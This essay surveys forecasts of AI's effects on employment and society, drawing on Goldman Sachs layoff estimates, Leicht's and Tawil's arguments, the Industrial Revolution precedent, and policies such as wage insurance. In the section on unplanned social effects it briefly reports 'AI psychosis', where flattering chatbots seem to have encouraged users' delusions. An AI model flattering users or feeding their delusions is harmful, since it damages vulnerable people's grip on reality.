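The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts layoffs directly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that American companies attributed 208,000 job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Because the count covers only announced layoffs, it misses hiring freezes, which the payroll data suggest are the main way employers have adjusted. It also includes any cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI.

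Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI have been erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted a record 38,579 in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over those five months, so the fall reflects changes in companies' plans and in how they explained their cuts more than changes in what AI can replace.

Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting these gains from the job losses would be a mistake, because the construction jobs end once the data centres are built and a laid-off graphic designer can seldom take one.

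The state of the economy may also explain much of the present calm. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew and dropped in recessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Firms seem to put off the unpleasant part of reorganising until they need to save money, much as Crowston and colleagues found at the electronics manufacturer.

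Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9 per cent of American workers. In June he put this at 15 million people over a decade, an average of 125,000 a month, or 25 times the monthly average in Goldman's layoff count. If half of them lost their jobs during a two-year recession, the figure in those years would be more than 310,000 a month. The estimate depends on the assumption that AI raises productivity by 15 per cent. If it is right, low layoffs for a few years would still be compatible with a very large total.

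### Whether early calm is a false signal

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects little disruption to employment at first, but for a different reason. In *AI & Jobs*, he argues that mass displacement is likely to follow a period of ordinary automation, and that people are wrong to treat the two as rival forecasts. At first, AI does particular tasks better or more cheaply than people, who move to the tasks that remain. Lower prices increase demand, new occupations appear, and total employment holds up. This period could include the substitution phase and much of the innovation phase.

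In Leicht's account, broad displacement begins once AI can do all the work in a field without people, and can do so in enough fields that displaced workers have nowhere to go. Leicht guesses this will come perhaps five years after ordinary automation begins, because many kinds of work are hard to train AI for and voters will resist.

Employers might still hire people after that, but the price of AI would limit what they paid. If AI can write a report for $20 and a person needs four hours, no employer will pay the person more than $5 an hour. If the price falls to $2, the limit falls to 50 cents an hour. This argument depends on AI being plentiful. If computing power were scarce, firms would bid up its price and use it for the most valuable work, which would leave better-paid work for people elsewhere.

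The order of events creates the false signal, because anyone who warned of mass displacement will seem to have been wrong while employment is stable and new jobs are appearing. Politicians may stop listening to these people just before their proposals become necessary. Leicht therefore wants people who expect displacement to say now that the job market will look normal at first, and governments to collect much better data on automation.

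The weakness of this argument is that we would also see stable employment if AI remained ordinary automation for good. Stable employment therefore isn't evidence for Leicht's sequence, and the five years are a guess. The two forecasts differ on what happens to people who lose their jobs. Under ordinary automation, most should eventually find comparable work, whereas under broad displacement, people in many unrelated occupations at once should take longer to find work and accept lower pay.

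There is a little evidence of the first kind of trouble. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are suffering most. But Goldman compares this with the past forty years of technological change, when displaced workers also suffered lasting harm while total employment grew, so it is not yet a sign of anything new.

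### Three views of AI and work

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), which divides participants in the debate into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar work within about a decade. The patient expect gradual change over several decades, and the excited expect AI to create more work for people than it removes.

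Forecasters disagree partly about how fast AI will become useful in real work and how fast firms will adopt it. Two tests from March 2026 show why people could disagree about the same technology. On well-defined professional tasks that took experts an average of seven hours, judges rated the best model's work as at least as good as a person's in 83 per cent of cases. On freelance projects that can take days, the best AI system met the human standard in about 4 per cent of cases. Models have improved since, but forecasters still have to decide which kind of test is more like a job.

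The other dispute is about how much new work will appear. In one study that Tawil cites, Finnish firms that bought automated machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23 per cent, because they used it to make new products. Employment does not grow in this way where demand is fixed. If a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-service tills and one supervisor, customers do not buy four times as much food. Tawil doubts that people would go to court twice as often if lawyers cost half as much.

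Tawil agrees with Leicht that the views could come true one after another, but leaves the order more open. After a slow start that seemed to prove the patient people right, a breakthrough could bring either the job losses that the alarmed people fear or the new work that the excited people hope for. Little change early on is therefore poor evidence against either outcome. Tawil's position is better for a forecaster than Leicht's because it doesn't require knowing in advance which change comes next.

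### British wages in early industrialisation

The Industrial Revolution is the usual example of new technology making countries rich and many of their workers poorer for a long time. Autor and Thompson write that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising, even though productivity surged. Historians often call this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of factory towns in the 1840s. They still disagree about how complete the stagnation was, partly because the answer depends on how they measure the prices workers paid.

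Hand weavers suffered most. Spinning machines at first made yarn cheap, which gave weavers more work, so somebody who studied them in 1800 would have wrongly concluded that machines were good for them. Then the power loom took over weaving itself, and their wages and employment fell sharply.

Whether Britain's early industrial wage stagnation is a guide to AI depends on what caused it. If owners kept most of the gains from new machines, the same could happen again, especially if AI needs fewer workers than factories did. But wages may have stagnated partly because there were few gains to share. Crafts found that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, although other inventions, particularly in textiles, added more. Britain also had a fast-growing population and long wars with France, which made food expensive. If slow growth was the main problem, a technology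 that raised output faster should raise wages sooner.

The precedent is weak evidence that AI will hold wages down for fifty years, because too many of the causes were specific to that period. It is much stronger evidence that a country's eventual prosperity can come too late for the people who lose their trades. Fifty years is longer than a working life, so even a forecaster who is confident that wages will recover should say when they will recover and which workers will benefit.

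### Social effects that nobody planned

Some of a technology's largest social effects, such as car-dependent suburbs, come from new uses that replace no existing job. AI companions are a current example. Companies developed chatbots mainly to answer questions and help with tasks, but some people began to treat them as friends or partners. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the spread of companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a popular term for cases in which a flattering chatbot seems to have encouraged a user's delusions.

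They argue that no one can predict such effects from the technology alone, because they arise from how people and technology interact. A test can show that a model writes warm and attentive messages, but not how many people will want them every evening, whether those people will then see their friends less, or whether a company will make the chatbot more flattering to keep them using it. These outcomes depend on loneliness, prices, product design and what other people find acceptable.

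Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasting how AI would develop up to 2026. They judge that he was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about even the direction of its social effects, which he has conceded. One essay can't establish that social forecasting always fails, but it is a fair test because the same person made both kinds of forecast at the same time.

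The claim is too strong if it means that nobody could have imagined AI companions. In the 1960s people confided in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built, and novelists and film-makers have often explored the idea. But it was hard to foresee when AI companions would become common and what harm or good they would do. Predicting that a harm will not occur is just as risky. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in September 2025 that the widely expected use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened, but American campaigns ran many AI-generated advertisements in the midterm elections of November 2026, some of them fabricated. This does not show that the advertisements changed many votes.

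Social effects can also arrive much sooner than economic ones. A person can start talking to an AI companion immediately, without a manager's approval or a new workflow, so AI companions can become common while most offices are still in the substitution phase.

Institutions have to respond to other people's use of AI, whether or not they use it themselves. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 10 per cent of the Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot said that chatbots had given them extra work, mostly monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI. A forecast based only on which of a teacher's tasks AI could do would have missed this extra work.

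### What a forecaster can still say

A forecaster who can't name the outcome can still give a range, provided it includes a date and the assumptions behind it. In 2025 Goldman's economists estimated that AI would displace 6 or 7 per cent of American workers if it were widely used, with a range of 3 to 14 per cent. The range is more useful than the central figure because a government that could cope with 3 per cent might be overwhelmed by 14. Forecasters should also estimate how quickly the losses might come, since the same total does more damage in a two-year recession than over a decade. For social effects, listing possible uses with rough probabilities is more honest than giving a single number.

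Each effect has different early signs. A fall in hiring of beginners suggests that tasks are being lost, while changes in a job's requirements suggest that employers are redrawing it. Hiring fewer beginners now would also leave fewer experienced staff in the 2030s. Autor and Thompson point out that firms can't all hire people trained elsewhere, and suggest that apprenticeships or arrangements like medical residencies could fill the gap. For unexpected uses, surveys asking people what they do with AI in their own time would give earlier warning than any economic statistic.

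Better records would help with all of these. Tawil wants the American government to work with AI developers and payroll companies to publish detailed data, because the government's main business survey records whether firms use AI but not how much. If researchers linked records of AI use to records of hiring and pay, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark, they could check whether the firms that use AI most are the ones that stop hiring.

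Tawil also suggests that researchers agree in advance on thresholds that would trigger stronger action. This would reduce the danger of a false signal, because a government could act without first settling the argument about AI. For example, it could expand help for displaced workers whenever their pay in new jobs fell below 80 per cent of their old pay in at least five unrelated occupations. People who are alarmed about AI and those who favour patience could both accept this rule, since they disagree about whether the threshold will be reached.

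Wage insurance suits this approach. It pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. If someone went from earning $60,000 to $45,000, a scheme that covered half the gap would pay them $7,500 a year. It costs little if few people lose their jobs, and a government can start it in one region, then enlarge it or let it lapse. Retraining is harder to get right because somebody has to choose which skills to teach. The benefits of one large American programme faded over time, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete.

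For social effects, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to adapt to harms that nobody foresaw. For example, before a regulator knows whether companion apps need stricter limits, it might review its rules every year and require app companies to report serious incidents. But a child who grows up with an AI companion, or a graduate who never gets a first job, can't have those years again when the evidence improves. Policies that protect such people therefore need to start on weaker evidence than other policies.
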